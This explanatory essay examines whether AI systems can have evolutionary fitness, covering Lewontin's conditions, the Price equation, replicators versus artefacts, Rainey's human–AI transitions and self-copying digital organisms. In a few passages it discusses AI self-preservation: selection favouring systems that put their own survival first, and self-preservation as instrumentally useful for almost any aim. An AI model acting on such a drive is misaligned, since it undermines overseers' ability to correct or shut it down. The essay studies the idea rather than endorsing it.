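# Whether AI systems can have evolutionary fitness

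## What fitness, heredity and trait mean in evolutionary theory

In evolutionary biology, the fitness of a variant is the expected number of its offspring, in a given environment, that can themselves reproduce. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed the word and much of the related vocabulary. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned that if people programmed AI systems wrongly, natural selection would favour those that put their own survival first. Others reply that machines are designed rather than naturally selected, so there is no reason for such drives to develop. Boudry and Friederich set out both positions in *The Selfish Machine?*. Judging between them requires knowing what passes from one AI system to the next and why some variants leave more copies than others.

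Most of these systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. An algorithm repeatedly runs the network on examples or tasks, scores the output, and shifts the weights slightly in a direction that improves the score. When training stops, the weights are a file that anyone who has it can copy exactly. A company that offers a chatbot loads the same weights onto many machines at once, and each running instance is a deployed copy. Conversation with a deployed copy does not ordinarily change its weights. Fine-tuning trains a duplicate of an existing model further, producing a modified descendant with somewhat different weights.

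### Three conditions that do not mention genes

The usual statement of evolution by natural selection comes from a geneticist. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions, here with heredity in the form that Lewontin later gave it:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Differential fitness: individuals of different kinds leave different numbers of offspring.
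3. Heredity: offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.

In 1970 Lewontin required a correlation between parents and offspring in fitness itself. The philosopher of biology Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, shows that this requirement is too strong. Suppose that tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones in one generation, and that height runs in families. The next generation will be taller on average, even if height no longer affects how many offspring anyone has. In this case height is heritable and evolves, although fitness is not heritable.

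Genes are missing from the list because the argument does not depend on how offspring come to resemble their parents. Lewontin wrote that a population would evolve whether the resemblance came from Mendelian genes, from material in the cell outside the nucleus, or from culture. Even the gene can be defined without mentioning DNA. The biologist George Williams defined it as any hereditary information on which selection acts several times faster than mutation changes it. *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces this definition to his 1966 book.

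One of Lewontin's examples is an experiment without organisms. The biochemist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies RNA, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Some of the copies contained errors, and the versions that were copied faster took over the mixture. One mutant resisted a chemical that inhibits RNA synthesis. With the inhibitor present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1; without it, both doubled every minute. The mutant was fitter only when the inhibitor was present, so a statement about fitness is incomplete unless it specifies the environment.

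On Lewontin's account, selection also doesn't require a struggle over scarce resources, so two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster.

Offspring need not be near-perfect copies of their parents for there to be heredity. Godfrey-Smith argues that, given the other conditions, it is enough if a parent and its offspring are more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. The likeness must also come from descent. If every chatbot on the market is polite because every customer wants politeness, an older chatbot and its successor will both be polite, but so will two chatbots with no common ancestor. That likeness comes from a shared environment, so it is not evidence of heredity.

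Reproduction matters as well. Godfrey-Smith imagines a population in which disease kills one type at a higher rate than another and nobody reproduces. The proportions change, but he is inclined to say that such culling is only a fragment of natural selection. Similarly, a company that switches off its three weakest models raises the average quality of the models still running, but none of them has reproduced. Survival does count towards fitness when there is also reproduction. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* defines an individual's fitness over a stretch of time as births minus deaths plus one, so an individual that survives without reproducing scores 1, and one that dies without offspring scores 0. But a population whose members can only survive or die will shrink and never produce anything new.

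Variation does not have to be random, and people can do the selecting. Godfrey-Smith holds that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. Engineers who decide which models to copy are part of those models' environment, as a pigeon breeder is part of the pigeon's, and their involvement alone does not settle whether a model has fitness.

### Expected offspring, actual offspring and the engineer's score

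In ordinary speech, a thing is fit if it suits its surroundings. Biologists have found little use for that sense because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* entry, measuring it would require listing all the "design problems" an environment poses and measuring how well each organism solves them, and nobody knows how to count those problems. In *Two Faces of Fitness* (2001), the philosopher Elliott Sober treats fitness as both a description of how an organism relates to its environment and a quantity that can be used to predict evolutionary change. A chatbot may suit its users very well and still have no fitness in the predictive sense, if suiting them has no effect on how many descendants it leaves.

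Counting actual offspring is the wrong way to measure fitness, because accidents also affect how many offspring something leaves. Suppose a popular website happens to link to one of two identical files, and thousands of people download that file while nobody downloads the other. The files differ enormously in realised reproduction but not in fitness, because nothing about either file made the link more likely. Biologists call change that comes from such accidents drift. If fitness meant the actual number of offspring, drift would be indistinguishable from selection, and the claim that the fittest leave the most offspring would be true by definition and would explain nothing.

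For this reason, many philosophers of biology treat fitness as a propensity, a disposition like fragility. An organism disposed to leave five offspring may die childless, just as a fragile glass may never break. The usual measure of this disposition is the expected number of offspring, which works well enough in most cases.

The average number of offspring fails as a measure of fitness in some cases. In an example that the encyclopedia takes from Robert Brandon, organism *a* leaves 2 offspring every year, while organism *b* leaves 1 in odd years and 3 in even years, and all their descendants do the same. Both average 2. After ten generations, *a* has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 descendants and *b* has 3⁵ = 243, because growth multiplies and a bad year reduces the total by more than a good year raises it. Pence and Ramsey, in *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, answer that such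 cases refute one formula for the propensity but not the idea that fitness is a propensity. Their replacement is in effect a long-run growth factor per generation, which is 2 for *a* and √3, or about 1.73, for *b*.

Timing causes a similar difficulty. In another of Godfrey-Smith's cases, every individual splits into two, but one type does so daily and the other every second day. The faster type takes over even though both have the same number of offspring per individual, because it multiplies by 2 each day and the slower type by about 1.41. For software, which people can copy in seconds or leave on a disk for years, the rate of copying may matter more than the number of copies each one produces.

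Engineers use "fitness" in a different sense that is easily confused with the biological one. In evolutionary computation, which searches for good programs by copying and altering candidates, a fitness function is a score that the engineer assigns to each candidate. Suppose an engineer scores a hundred programs, keeps the best ten and makes ten altered copies of each. The first- and tenth-place programs have different scores but the same biological fitness, ten copies each. The eleventh may have scored only slightly lower than the tenth, but its fitness is zero. The score determines which programs reproduce, through a rule the engineer chose, but it is a different quantity from fitness. By contrast, the algorithm in ordinary neural network training uses the score to adjust one set of weights, and no rival set leaves more or fewer descendants because of it.

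### The Price equation

A formula from George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory in middle age, makes it possible to see selection and inheritance separately. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, published it for gene frequencies; the general form is

Δz̄ = Cov(w,z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

where z is any measurable character, z̄ its average in the population, and Δz̄ the change in that average from one generation to the next. The letter w stands for fitness and w̄ for average fitness. Cov(w,z) is the covariance of the two: the average of w times z, minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive when individuals with more of the character leave more offspring. Δz is the difference between a parent and the average of its own offspring, and E means the average over all parents.

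*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) derives the equation by letting qᵢ be the share of type i among the ancestors and qᵢ′ the share of descendants that come from type i, whatever those descendants are like. By the definition of fitness, qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ/w̄. The change in the average trait value is Σqᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σqᵢzᵢ. Adding and subtracting Σqᵢ′zᵢ turns this into Σ(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σqᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ). The first sum, usually called selection, comes from changes in each type's share and equals Cov(w,z)/w̄. The second, usually called transmission, comes from changes between parents and their own offspring and equals E(wΔz)/w̄.

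Suppose a population is split evenly between two variants of a model, one with some trait (z = 1) and one without it (z = 0). The average z̄ is then the trait's share, 0.50. The variant with the trait leaves 3 copies and the other leaves 1, so average fitness is 2. The average of fitness (w) times z is (3 × 1 + 1 × 0)/2 = 1.5, and the product of their averages is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the covariance is 0.5. Dividing by the average fitness gives 0.25. If every copy is faithful, the transmission term is zero and the trait's share rises from 0.50 to 0.75.

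Suppose a quarter of the first variant's copies lose the trait, perhaps because somebody fine-tunes them for another purpose. That variant's copies then average 0.75 where the parent had 1, so Δz is −0.25 for that variant and 0 for the other. The transmission term is (3 × −0.25 + 1 × 0)/2, divided by the mean fitness of 2, or −0.1875. The share of copies with the trait therefore reaches only 0.5625. Counting copies gives the same result. If there are 100 of each variant at the start, they leave 300 and 100 copies, and 75 of the 300 lose the trait, so 225 of the 400 copies have it.

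| What happens in copying | Selection | Transmission | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy is faithful | +0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A quarter of the bearers' copies lose the trait | +0.25 | −0.1875 | 0.5625 |
| A third of the bearers' copies lose the trait | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| A coin toss decides for every copy, whoever the parent was | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.50 |

The last two rows end at the same figure for different reasons. When a third of the bearers' copies lose the trait, two thirds still have it and none of the other copies do. There is plenty of heredity, but the steady loss happens to cancel the advantage in copying. With the coin toss there is no heredity, so a three-to-one advantage in copying has no effect on how common the trait becomes, however long it lasts.

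If the loss of a quarter recurs in every generation, the trait does not take over. Its share climbs more and more slowly and settles at 0.625, where the gain from selection equals the loss in copying. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011), an earlier paper in Frank's series, treats this balance in general form. Because selection and loss can balance, Lewontin's conditions are not strictly sufficient for change. Godfrey-Smith works through an example of Brandon's with twelve people, four rich, four middling and four poor. Two of the rich have two children each, two of the poor have none, everyone else has one, and wealth is strongly heritable. But children tend to be a little poorer than their parents, and the new generation has exactly the same distribution of wealth as the old.

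The Price equation is an identity. It holds for any two populations whose members can be matched as ancestors and descendants, and without further assumptions it predicts nothing about later generations. Critics have called it empty, and Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer's remark that one wins by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, accepts the comparison but replies that the remark is exactly what a child learning the game needs to know. On this view, the equation defines selection, and predictions have to come from a model of the particular case.

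The Price equation's generality is a reason for caution when applying it to AI. Price (1970) noted that the same formula gives the change in average IQ between the students who enter a course and those who finish it, if dropping out depends on IQ, even though no student has reproduced. Price's later manuscript, *The Nature of Selection* (1995), distinguishes the picking of a subset, as when a shopper chooses apples, from Darwinian selection, where the offspring are new entities and can outnumber their parents. Because the equation covers both, a positive covariance between some feature of AI models and their continued use could reflect only the picking of a subset, and calling it evolution requires evidence of descendants. If w counts the copies actually made, the covariance will also include the effects of luck. Gardner recommends using expected fitness for w to exclude them.

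### Traits, adaptations and side effects

An evolutionary trait is a heritable feature that varies within a population. It is an adaptation if it exists because it raised the fitness of earlier bearers. This depends on the trait's history, so an adaptation may no longer be useful, and a useful feature may be too new to be an adaptation. A feature that engineers build into every model from the start may be extremely useful without being an adaptation in this sense, because there were never variants without it for selection to act against.

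Some features spread only because they occur together with others. Price describes a prospector who picks out ore by its visible gold. If silver happens to occur in the same rock, the chosen samples will also be richer in silver, even though the prospector cannot see it. Similarly, suppose that users prefer models that answer correctly, that developers build new models from the preferred ones, and that the correct models also happen to write at length. Long answers will then become more common from one generation to the next. Both features covary with fitness in the Price equation, and one cannot tell from the covariances alone which feature caused the difference in fitness. To find out, one would have to separate them, for instance by offering users some models that are correct and brief and others that are wrong and long-winded.

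A learned response is a behaviour that training or feedback produces within the history of one system, as when a dog learns to sit. Price counted trial-and-error learning as a kind of selection in his broad sense, but it selects among the responses of a single learner, which need not leave offspring. A learned response becomes a candidate for an evolutionary trait when copying passes it on. This doesn't happen to a dog's tricks, but whatever training has written into a model's weights is copied each time somebody duplicates the file. Whether it then counts as an adaptation depends on whether it affected how many duplicates people made.

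### Paradigm and marginal cases

Meeting Lewontin's conditions is a matter of degree, and a population can meet them while resembling a population of finches very little. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith placed populations in an abstract space with several dimensions and distinguished paradigm cases from marginal ones. Boudry and Friederich apply the scheme to AI. Among the dimensions they list are:

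- how faithfully reproduction copies the parent
- how far the population has specialised reproductive parts, as animals have eggs and sperm
- how smooth the fitness landscape is, meaning whether small changes in a variant make small differences to its success
- how far success depends on the individual's own features and not on accident.

Paradigm cases of evolution by natural selection have abundant variation, high but imperfect copying fidelity, a fairly smooth fitness landscape and specialised reproduction. Marginal cases fall short on at least one of these. Empires grow at different rates because of their own features, but they have no clear births. Most computer viruses reproduce at different rates but don't mutate or recombine, so selection has no new variation to build on. AI systems are also copied digitally, and such copying is so accurate that errors are an unlikely source of useful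 variation. Boudry and Friederich ask whether variation among AI systems will come from copying errors or from designers' deliberate changes.

Boudry and Friederich point to further differences between AI development and paradigm cases of evolution. In paradigm cases, offspring inherit from only a few parents, so lineages form a branching tree, whereas AI developers borrow methods from one another, so lineages merge as well as branch. Developers also make large leaps, with some idea of what will result. Boudry and Friederich consider this foresight the most important difference. Godfrey-Smith's 2007 paper allows a milder reading, on which selection can still occur when variation is directed, but may explain less of the outcome because the direction of the variation already explains so much. On both views, even if AI development satisfies Lewontin's conditions, as the AI safety researcher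 Dan Hendrycks has argued, it remains open how much of what we know about evolved animals applies to AI.

### The questions to ask of any case

According to Gardner, any claim about selection has four parts: a unit, the population in which the units compete, the character that is changing, and the quantity that drives the change, which in biology is fitness. For AI systems, it helps to cover these parts with four questions and add a fifth about goals, which biologists can usually skip.

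1. What is the unit? It might be a file of weights, a running copy, a whole family of models, a short program in a computer's memory, or a piece of text that people pass around. Separate answers for separate units are possible within one system.
2. What is copied? Something must pass from the earlier thing to the later one. A replicator in the biologist's sense passes on changes in its own structure, and an artefact that a factory makes afresh each time does not.
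3. Where does variation arise, and is it inherited? Errors, random alteration, training and design are all possible sources. A change that disappears when a conversation ends contributes nothing to the next generation, however useful it was.
4. What decides how many copies each variant leaves? The cause may be the variant's own behaviour, the taste of users, a rule in an engineer's program, a company's budget or chance. Only where some heritable difference among the variants makes the difference in copies has that feature been under selection.
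5. Does the system represent its own survival as a goal? Such a persistence goal is a fact about what guides the system's behaviour, and it is independent of the other four answers. Spiegelman's RNA had fitness and no goals whatever. Conversely, almost any aim is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running, and Boudry and Friederich treat this as a separate route to self-preservation, one that a machine could take without having been through natural selection at all.

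## What separates a replicator from an artefact

The word "replicator" comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who wanted a general term for anything that plays the part in evolution that genes play in living things. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) he defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". The best replicators produce many accurate copies and last a long time in the form of those copies. Dawkins used the word "vehicles" for the bodies that replicators build and that help them multiply. A gene is a replicator, for example, and the animal that carries it is a vehicle.

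Taken literally, the definition also covers cars, since a factory makes thousands that are alike, but Dawkins's reasons for excluding whole organisms show that he meant something narrower. Sexual reproduction breaks up each parent's combination of genes, so offspring are not copies of either parent. Organisms also generally cannot pass on changes in their own structure, so Dawkins excluded even those that reproduce asexually, although their genomes are replicators.

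The philosopher David Hull thought that biologists arguing over whether selection acts on genes or on organisms had confused two roles. Godfrey-Smith (2000) sets out Hull's definitions in *The Replicator in Retrospect*. A replicator passes on its structure largely intact through successive replications. An interactor deals with its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that makes some replicators leave more copies than others. When soot darkened the trees of industrial England, birds caught more of the pale moths than of the dark ones. The moths were the interactors and the genes for wing colour were the replicators.

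Hull preferred "interactor" to "vehicle" because a vehicle merely carries something else around. Some stretches of DNA spread within a genome because of what they themselves do, so one entity can be both replicator and interactor. In a chatbot, different things fill these roles. People copy the file of weights, but users deal with the running program, and their experience of it may affect how many people copy the file.

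McMullin's *Replicators don't!* (1995) objects that Dawkins uses "replicator" in at least two fundamentally different ways. Dawkins introduced replicators partly to explain what benefits from adaptations. On his account, wings and webs exist for the good of genes, while DNA, as he put it in *Replicators and Vehicles*, is not "for" anything. But no single DNA molecule lasts long enough to benefit from the evolution of a wing, so the selfish gene had to be, in Dawkins's words, "all replicas of a particular bit of DNA, distributed throughout the world". McMullin replies that this makes the replicator a lineage, a chain of similar things connected by descent, and that a lineage only gets longer or branches and is not copied as a molecule is.

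Godfrey-Smith considers a similar ambiguity usually harmless, but it is more harmful in discussions of AI, where one name may refer to a file, all the copies of that file, or a series of successive models. "This model has survived for five years" might mean that nobody has deleted a particular file, or that the original is gone but modified descendants are in use. It makes sense to count the offspring of an individual file, but the lineage is what persists.

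### A dent, a smudge and a changed weight

Godfrey-Smith defines a copy more exactly. Y is a replicate of X if the two are similar in the relevant respects and X helped to produce Y in a way that accounts for the similarity. This suggests a practical test, which is to change X and see whether the same change appears in Y.

A car is not a replicator, because changes to it do not pass to later cars. If a driver dents a door, the next car off the line still has a smooth one, because the factory works from drawings and moulds, not from the driver's car. The two cars are alike because they have a common source. A change in the drawings does appear in every car built from them. If engineers make each year's drawings by revising the previous year's, the drawings may well be replicators. The mathematician John von Neumann described a similar arrangement in his design for a machine that builds others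 like itself. The machine follows a description to build its offspring and also copies the description into them. Damage to the machine's body does not change the description, so the offspring do not inherit the damage.

Some parts of living things fail the test too. Godfrey-Smith uses human thumbs as an example of something that recurs reliably in every generation but isn't a replicator. If a parent has a scarred thumb, the child is born without the scar.

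A photocopied page is a replicator with respect to its marks but not its paper. A smudge on the page appears in its copies and in copies of those copies, while the thickness of each copy depends on the paper in the tray. Godfrey-Smith makes the same point about the parts of organisms, which can transmit some changes of state but not others.

It also matters which page people photocopy. If an office makes a hundred copies from one master, a smudge on one copy isn't passed on, because nobody copies that sheet. One proposal by Kim Sterelny and two colleagues, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, therefore requires that a replicator's copies are themselves copied.

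Copying a computer file rarely introduces errors, but if someone changes one number in a file of weights, every later copy of that file has the new number. The company that runs a chatbot loads each running copy from a master file, so a memory fault in one running copy does not ordinarily appear in the next. Later copies inherit a change only if it gets into a file from which people make further files, as happens in fine-tuning. The same chatbot can thus be an artefact as a running program and a replicator as a file.

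Selection in the immune system similarly fails to reach the next generation. During an infection, the cells that make antibodies mutate at a very high rate, and those whose antibodies fit the invader best multiply most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as selection within a single body. But these cells don't produce eggs or sperm, and the successful ones die with the animal. Selection among variants on a company's servers could likewise have no effect on the company's next model, unless someone copied the most successful variant back into the master file.

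### Viruses and outside machinery

Neither a page nor a file can copy itself, but Godfrey-Smith denies that a replicator has to do the copying. It need only be responsible, given the surrounding machinery, for the way its copies resemble it. Lewontin objected in 1991 that genes are not self-replicating either, because a complex machinery of proteins makes new genes using the old ones as models. Godfrey-Smith agrees that genes do not copy themselves and suggests that "replicatee" would often be the better word.

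Biologists cannot require that anything that reproduces be self-sufficient, because that would exclude viruses and, with them, some of the fastest evolution known. A virus has no machinery of its own for making proteins and multiplies only inside a cell. In a retrovirus such as HIV, the genetic sequence is copied from RNA into DNA and back into RNA, and each new virus gets a newly made coat, so no part of the parent needs to end up in the offspring. Later viruses still inherit mutations in the sequence, which is how HIV becomes resistant to drugs.

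The philosopher James Griesemer proposed that reproduction is more basic than replication and that it requires material overlap, where part of the parent becomes part of the offspring. Cell division meets this requirement, but retroviruses and files do not, since copying a file to another computer transfers a pattern and no matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Griesemer later replied that critics had read too much into the requirement and that his main concern was that parents should cause their offspring.

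Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book divides reproducers into three kinds, one of which includes viruses. A bacterium is a simple reproducer, because it reproduces with its own machinery, given energy and raw materials. An animal is a collective reproducer, because its cells can themselves reproduce. Viruses and chromosomes are scaffolded reproducers, because something else copies them or they are copied as part of a larger thing that reproduces. A file of weights is also a scaffolded reproducer. A self-copying program is more like a bacterium, although it still needs a computer to run on.

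AI models can have fitness even though they depend on people and computers to copy them, but this dependence affects what determines their fitness. A feature that leads people to make more copies of a model raises the model's fitness, just as a mutation that leads cells to make more copies of a virus raises the virus's. Dawkins called a replicator active if it influences its own chances of being copied and passive if it doesn't, a distinction that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of machine replication, adopts. A change in the weights that doesn't affect what a model does is passive, and can become common only through drift.

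### Offspring that are not copies

Godfrey-Smith argues that evolution does not always need replicators, although Dawkins and Hull tended to write as if it did. His reason is that Lewontin's requirement of heredity is weaker than a requirement of copying. A child of two parents inherits from both but is not a replicate of either, since neither parent alone accounts for what the child is like.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two parents. One has size 0.75 and leaves three offspring, of sizes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.95. The other has size 1 and leaves four, of sizes 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1. The parents differ by 0.25, but their offspring average 0.85 and 0.9, a difference of only 0.05. Heritability, the share of a difference between parents that reappears in their offspring, is therefore 0.05/0.25, or 0.2. The average size in the population still rises from 0.875 to about 0.879,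 because the larger parent had more offspring. Perfect copying would have raised it to about 0.893. Evolution can thus occur without faithful copying, but in this example imperfect copying removes four fifths of the gain from selection.

Faithful copying may be a product of evolution. In *Selection without replicators*, Wilkins, Stanyon and Musgrave argue that a Darwinian process was already under way among the chemical systems that preceded genes. In computer models by the philosopher Pierrick Bourrat, populations that start without heredity tend to evolve towards replication once the fidelity of inheritance can change in small, random steps.

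Whether one thing is a copy of another depends on how finely one describes them, which is a further reason not to rely too much on replication. If a developer fine-tunes a model to write better legal letters, almost every number in the model's file may change, yet a user who asks both versions about cooking may be unable to tell them apart. There is no need to decide whether the new model is a copy, because heredity does not depend on the answer.

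Inheritance can also pass through a different physical form. When a young bird hears an adult's song, the sound shapes connections in its brain that it later uses to produce the song, so the pattern alternates between brains and air. Godfrey-Smith thinks that cultural transmission often involves such changes of form, and that when many influences shape the result, it becomes hard to identify any one thing as the replicator. Developers sometimes train a new model on text that an older model wrote, and the new model can pick up some of the older one's habits even though nobody copied its weights. The older model is then one influence among many, and the strength of the inheritance has to be measured case by case.

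### Persistence as fitness

Some writers, including the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard and the biologist Ford Doolittle, go further and drop reproduction as well as replication. They hold that natural selection can work through differences in how long things persist. Dawkins remarked in 1976 that the survival of the fittest is a special case of "survival of the stable", since life presumably began among molecules that could only last or fall apart. Persistence also seems easier to judge where offspring are hard to count. A plant that spreads by cuttings may be one individual or hundreds, as Charlat, Ariew and colleagues point out in *Natural Selection beyond Life?* (2021), and the number of its offspring depends on that choice.

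If survival is all that counts, a rock has fitness too. Charlat and colleagues observe that fitness in this sense is the same thing as stability, and every physical object is stable to some degree. The sea wears down chalk pebbles faster than granite ones, so the share of granite on a beach rises. Hardness and survival covary positively in the Price equation, and by that standard natural selection happens almost everywhere.

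Persistence alone cannot explain most of what biologists need natural selection to explain, even if a defender of the persistence view accepts that the rock has fitness. As the previous section noted, a population whose members can only survive or die will shrink and produce nothing new. Charlat and colleagues model a population in which an outside source replaces the losses. Green objects have an 80% chance of surviving each time step and blue ones a 40% chance, and each replacement is equally likely to be green or blue. The system settles when green and blue losses are equal. In a population of 100, this happens at 75 green and 25 blue, when 15 of each colour are lost per step. (Charlat and colleagues give the blue share as a fifth, but their survival rates imply a quarter.) The less stable type never disappears, however long the process runs.

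Charlat and colleagues then let the objects reproduce, so the colour of each replacement depends on how common each colour already is. In a simulated population of 1,000, the blue objects die out. After that, a new chance improvement almost certainly arises in an object that already has the earlier one. Wings and eyes need many such steps in succession. Charlat and colleagues allow that sorting objects by stability may count as natural selection in a broad sense, but they reserve "evolution by natural selection" for cases with reproduction. That distinction seems right, since it separates the pebbles from the finches while recognising what they have in common.

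On the persistence view, an AI system that runs for fifty years and that nobody ever copies has fitness, and more of it than a system that breaks down after a year. If fitness means expected offspring, the system's fitness depends on why nobody copied it. Its fitness is zero if nobody could have copied it, but may have been higher if people could easily have done so and it was just unlucky.

On either view, selection cannot act on a single system like this one, because selection changes the proportions of different variants. Its operators might update it every month, and it might become very good at staying in service. Lewontin called this kind of change transformational, because the thing itself changes, and contrasted it with variational change, in which some variants become more common than others. Any trait the system acquired that kept it in service would be a learned response or a piece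 of design, not an adaptation.

### Products that became lineages

An artefact need not remain one. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has examined how something that a lineage produces might come to have descendants of its own, or become part of what parents pass on to their offspring. This work concerns what biologists call major transitions in individuality, in which things that once reproduced separately became parts of a larger individual. For example, two kinds of microbe merged to form the complex cell, and separate cells of this kind later became animals and plants. Most accounts of these transitions start from lineages that already existed, but *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) considers components that a lineage generates itself. In an autogenic transition, such a component becomes a reliable part of inheritance, and the resulting whole begins to vary,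 reproduce and evolve as a unit.

Most things that replicators produce never become independent replicators. The membranes a cell makes remain parts of the cell. When a gene is duplicated by accident, the spare copy may acquire a new function, but it still belongs to the same organism. Tools and languages have changed the conditions in which people live and reproduce. They also spread and change in ways that resemble evolution, but they still depend on people to maintain them.

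Transmissible cancers are the exception. An ordinary tumour grows from the cells of one animal and dies with it, but in dogs, Tasmanian devils and some marine shellfish, tumour cells have moved from one animal to another and kept dividing. These lineages have accumulated mutations and been under selection over many generations. A mutation in one dog's tumour can appear in the tumours of the dogs it infects, so the cancer, unlike the dented car, passes the test. Cells that began as part of a dog's body have become a population with its own fitness, which is separate from the fitness of dogs and opposed to it.

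The cancers are a limited precedent for AI. They formed new lineages without becoming part of their hosts' reproduction, so they are not autogenic transitions. As an example of that further step, Rainey points to experiments with microbes, in which mutant cells that exploited simple groups of cells could, in suitable conditions, start new groups, much as eggs and sperm start new animals. In both examples the new lineage consisted of cells, which came from a long line of dividing cells and already had the machinery for division. A hammer has no such machinery. Weights fall somewhere between cells and hammers, because they contain no copying machinery but computers that can copy them are common.

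### Routes to a joint individual

Rainey describes three ways in which AI and humans might become parts of a new evolutionary individual. In one, which Rainey calls "persistence without descent", the AI never reproduces. It persists while its developers retrain and update it, and it gradually changes which people do well and have children. Rainey thinks that today's large language models broadly fit this description because they do not reproduce independently, but this is doubtful. The description fits a model that developers overwrite at each update. If they instead fine-tune a copy and keep the original, the copy is a descendant of the original. The model needs outside machinery to reproduce, but that does not rule out descent, since viruses need it too.

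Another route begins with AI systems that form lineages of their own, with inherited variation and selection. Humans could then form partnerships with them, like those between symbiotic species. If both partners did better together, their reproductive interests might align. Those interests might also diverge, and the partnership would then need a way to punish or avoid uncooperative partners, as biological symbioses do.

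Rainey's clearest candidate for an autogenic transition is AI that children inherit. In his example, social institutions give every child an AI system derived from those the child's parents used. A stable rule of transmission is enough, so nothing has to enter the human genome. A change in the parents' system would appear in the child's, and selection could act on the human and AI as a unit. Rainey sees the beginnings of this in families that hand down devices, data and subscriptions.

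Heredity is a difficult requirement for this route to meet, because a child's AI would have to resemble the parents' AI more than it resembled other families' AI. If every child received the latest model from the same few companies, the systems would be alike because they shared a supplier, and would differ between families only in the personal data and settings handed down. Models also go out of date within a few years, while human generations take decades, so the inherited part would have to survive many changes of model.

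Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg had put forward the general idea in a 2025 paper asking whether humans and AI could become a single evolutionary individual. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary of that paper, lists the early signs they see. AI already influences people's choice of partner, their careers and their access to education. People train AI systems that then shape how people behave. The more people rely on AI for memory and decisions, the harder it becomes to manage without it. In the future Rainey and Hochberg imagine, humans would supply reproduction and energy, and AI would handle information.

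These signs are evidence of dependence and influence. People also depend on writing and electricity, and have not formed a new individual with either. By Rainey's own criterion, a human and an AI would have to reproduce as a unit and pass on its features to count as a new individual. None of the listed signs involves this. He calls the analysis speculative.

Businesses might meet the criterion sooner than families. Firms vary and compete, but they do not ordinarily reproduce. Rainey suggests that this could change if a firm's routines, accumulated knowledge and training methods were held in a portable AI system. Someone could copy the system to a new place and recruit staff to work with it, and the new firm would resemble its parent because it had inherited the system. Competition would favour firms that produced the most successful offspring. Rainey expects such firms to choose and keep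 employees according to how well they complied with the system's routines.

In every known major transition, the parts lost much of their independence. When two microbes formed the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies it with energy. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, and that having created AI would not protect them, because selection acting on the combined entity does not depend on where its parts came from. Hochberg is calmer and calls such a transformation "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life. Both can be right, because the complex cell has been a lasting success even though the mitochondrion has lost most of its genome.

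## Digital organisms that copy themselves and evolve

A program most clearly has fitness when it contains the instructions for copying itself. Researchers have kept populations of such programs, known as digital organisms, since about 1990, mostly to study evolution. Each organism is a short list of instructions that runs on a virtual machine, a program that imitates a simple computer.

A program that can copy itself will not necessarily evolve. In 1989 Steen Rasmussen, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, filled a virtual machine with self-copying programs like those that players had written for the computer game CoreWars. According to *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, these programs overwrote their neighbours whenever they copied themselves, and the populations soon died out. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues,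 2018), the biologist Thomas Ray had more success with Tierra, a system whose instructions he designed to tolerate errors. A later system, Avida, began at Caltech in 1993 and became the most widely used.

### How a program copies itself

Ray wrote Tierra's first organism by hand, in 80 instructions. It first finds its two ends, which it recognises by short patterns of instructions that do nothing when they run. It then claims a block of memory for a daughter, copies its instructions into the block and divides. The daughter joins one queue for processor time and another for removal. The mother keeps claiming memory, copying and dividing in an endless loop, without examining itself again (Ray, 1995).

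Replication in Avida has the same three steps. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) lists them as allocating memory, copying the program into it, and splitting the new memory from the old. A loop in the program copies one instruction at a time into the new memory.

The virtual machine introduces some copying errors by design. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) explains that, with a probability set by the experimenter, the machine writes a random instruction instead of the one it has just read. Other errors come from the program's own instructions. Lehman and colleagues describe Avida organisms with genomes about twice the normal length. A mutation had added a second copy instruction to the copying loop, so the program checked only after every two instructions whether it had reached the end. If such a program has 51 instructions, it checks after copying the 50th and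 then after the 52nd, which is the first instruction again. It stops only after copying 102 instructions, which make two full copies of itself.

Unlike a dent in a car, both kinds of error are heritable, because the daughter uses its own altered list of instructions when it reproduces.

### Competition for time and space

*Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes Tierra, Ray's system of self-copying programs, in which processor time corresponds to energy and memory to material. Tierra has no fitness function. The virtual machine divides processor time evenly among the programs, and a routine called the reaper makes room by removing the oldest programs or those that have made the most errors. A program that needs fewer steps to copy itself therefore leaves more copies in the same time. In runs that favoured small size, the 80-instruction program Ray started with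 had self-copying descendants as short as 22 instructions by the next morning.

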